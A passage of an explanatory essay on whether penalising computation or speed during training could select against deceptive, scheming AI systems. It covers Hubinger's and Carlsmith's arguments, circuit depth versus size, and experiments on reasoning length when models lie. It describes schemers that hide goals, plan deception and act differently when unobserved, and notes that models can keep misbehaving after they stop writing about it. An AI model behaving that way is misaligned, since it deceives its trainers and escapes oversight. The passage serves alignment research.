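Memory reduces the computation that deception requires per task. Suppose working out the deceptive strategy takes 2,000 tokens. At the earlier penalty of 0.00005 per token, doing this on every task would lower each score by 0.1. If the system can save its conclusion and reuse it on 10,000 tasks, the average penalty falls to 0.00001 per task. The 2022 post concludes that a speed prior may stop working once a system can carry memories from one training task to the next, and recommends against building such systems.

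Carlsmith has a partial reply. A stored conclusion takes up space, which offsets some of the advantage of a simpler goal. Training might also keep the useful habit of doing well and discard the hidden goal that first led to it. And a schemer can't store an answer about whether to act now, because it has to keep checking.

A penalty on written tokens may not measure any of the extra computation that deception requires. Carlsmith's ten steps take place inside the network, so a token count doesn't include them, nor does it include a plan that training has already stored there.

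Hubinger raises the problem that training might produce a program that itself searches for other programs to solve each task, and the quickest search tends to find short programs rather than fast ones. Suppose a 10-bit program solves the task, and a 20-bit program solves it 100 times faster. A search could try programs in order of length, running each for as long as the program it is looking for needs. Finding the 20-bit program this way would still take about five times as long, because more than a million programs are shorter than 20 bits, while only 2,046 have ten bits or fewer. A penalty on total time would therefore favor a search that settles on the short program, and researchers fear that short programs may be deceptive.

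Hubinger notes that simplicity has a similar weakness, because the simplest search won't necessarily look for the simplest program in the same sense. According to the 2022 post, such searches within searches probably aren't worth the computation, since training with a little more effort should find the better method directly.

### When the penalty is too strong

A weak preference for speed may not rule out deception, but a very strong one can prevent the system from generalizing. The fastest way to answer a question is often to look it up, so if the penalty on time is strong enough, training produces a lookup table that lists the answer to every training example and can't answer new ones.

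Weaker penalties can produce shortcuts that fail in the same way. Hubinger imagines a program that predicts how balls bounce in a box. Checking every pair of 100 balls for collisions takes 4,950 checks. If the balls in the training examples hit only their nearest neighbors, a program that checks six neighbors for each ball needs only 300 checks. This shortcut works perfectly in training but breaks down when the balls start to mix. A preference for short programs would favor the general rule, because "check every pair" is simpler to write.

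More varied training examples would help, since a table or shortcut that covers them all would have to be larger or slower. Balancing speed against simplicity would also help, but the designer would have to find the right balance without being able to see which programs are deceptive.

Selecting for speed may also make a system less useful. As networks get larger in experiments, their errors on new examples often fall, rise to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit its training examples, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Hubinger points out that the smallest network that fits the examples would be near the peak. Developers would be unlikely to accept the extra errors while their competitors build larger networks.

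But those experiments usually make networks wider, and a commenter on Hubinger's post objected that a wider network takes about as long to run as a narrow one when the computation within each layer can run in parallel. Hubinger agrees that the evidence against penalizing depth is much weaker, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. The human brain is also some evidence that a preference for speed is compatible with intelligence, since it has a lot of memory but is slow at long sequences of steps. Overall, Hubinger thinks favoring speed probably makes AI safer but may make it less competitive.

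### Depth, size and time

The systems that a penalty selects depend on how the designer measures computation. The designer can describe a program as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates, and measure the circuit's size or depth. Size is the number of gates. Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which limits how quickly the circuit can finish.

| Circuit | Depth | Size |
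|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50 | 1,000 |
| Deceptive, plans before starting the task | 60 | 1,100 |
| Deceptive, plans alongside the task | 50 | 1,300 |
| Lookup table for about a million inputs | 20 | over 1,000,000 |

A penalty on depth selects the lookup table. Even if the designer rules out lookup tables, this penalty can't distinguish the honest circuit from the deceptive one that plans in parallel with the task. A penalty on size selects the honest circuit. It also leaves no balance between description length and circuit size to adjust, because shorter descriptions and smaller circuits largely go together. Hubinger considers it the most promising version for that reason, but has no argument that size strikes the right balance to exclude deception.

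Another choice is whether to penalize a program's longest running time on any task or its average running time over all tasks. Suppose the hardest task needs ten passes through the network and a typical one needs two. A limit of ten leaves eight spare passes on a typical task, which a deceptive program can use to scheme without penalty. A penalty on the average discourages this. But a program that schemes on one task in a thousand, and takes twice as long on that task, raises its average by only about 0.1 percent.

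Another commenter on Hubinger's post proposed "realizable-speed" priors, which favor whatever would run fastest on a physically possible machine. On such a machine, gates take up room and signals take time to travel along wires. In a lookup table with a billion entries, a signal passes through only about 30 two-way branches to reach the right entry, but it also has to travel there. If the entries fill a three-dimensional block, the distance to the farthest one grows with the cube root of their number, so it is on the order of 1,000 gate-widths. If heat forces the designer to spread them out more, the distance grows with the square root and reaches about 32,000 gate-widths.

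A giant table is therefore slow on such a machine, while a small circuit that works out the answer stays fast. This penalizes the most extreme lookup tables without a separate preference for simplicity. It does less against deception, because a circuit with 30 percent more gates is only about 9 percent wider in each direction, so planning alongside the task would add little time. The commenter also expected that this prior would break problems into parts better than a penalty on size would, but hadn't tested it.

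### Do models reason more when they lie?

Experiments on language models can test one step of the argument, the claim that dishonesty takes more computation. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions. They told each model to answer as a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who doesn't care what is true. The models nearly always gave right answers as truth-tellers and wrong ones as liars.

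| Model | Reasoning tokens for truthful answers, compared with lies | Compared with careless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer |

Gemma's figures include only the answers it reasoned about. It skipped reasoning on 28.4 percent of truthful answers and 5.8 percent of lies, so the gap across all its answers is wider. In their written reasoning, the models often found the right answer, ruled it out, and then chose among the wrong ones.

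That fits the argument, but the careless answers complicate it. Morales and colleagues expected them to take the least reasoning, because someone who doesn't care about the truth has no need to work it out. But they took about as much as lies, and in Qwen's case 29.4 percent more. The models used some of the extra tokens to work out what the unusual role required, or whether the instruction was a test. A system with a hidden goal wouldn't need to interpret an instruction to lie, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from deception itself.

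Giving a model less room to reason may not make it more honest. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models everyday dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's work, and correcting the mistake will cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models either answered immediately or first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

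Without reasoning, the open models favored the honest option about 80 percent of the time. Reasoning made them more likely to recommend it, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments that found the opposite tendency in people, who were more honest under time pressure, as the speed argument would predict.

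They suggest that the models' deceptive answers are less stable. Rewording a dilemma or sampling another answer changed deceptive recommendations much more often than honest ones, so a long chain of thought gives a model more chances to switch back to an honest answer. A second model that read the reasoning with the decision removed recognized 97 percent of the cases that ended in honest advice, but only 53 percent of those that ended in deceptive advice, about as well as guessing.

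The two findings are compatible. A model told to lie may need extra tokens to do so, while a model without that instruction may use extra tokens to reach a more honest answer. A length penalty could therefore discourage elaborate lies but also cut reasoning that would have led to a more honest answer. However, Yuan and colleagues measured advice to users, not whether a model deceived its own trainers.

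Neither experiment shows whether a penalty would select against deceptive systems, because neither trained a model under one. A closer test would start with a model that researchers had given a hidden goal, train copies of it with and without a length penalty, and check whether each copy still pursued the goal when it seemed to be unobserved. The test couldn't rely on written reasoning alone, because a model can keep misbehaving after it stops writing about it, as Baker's models did.
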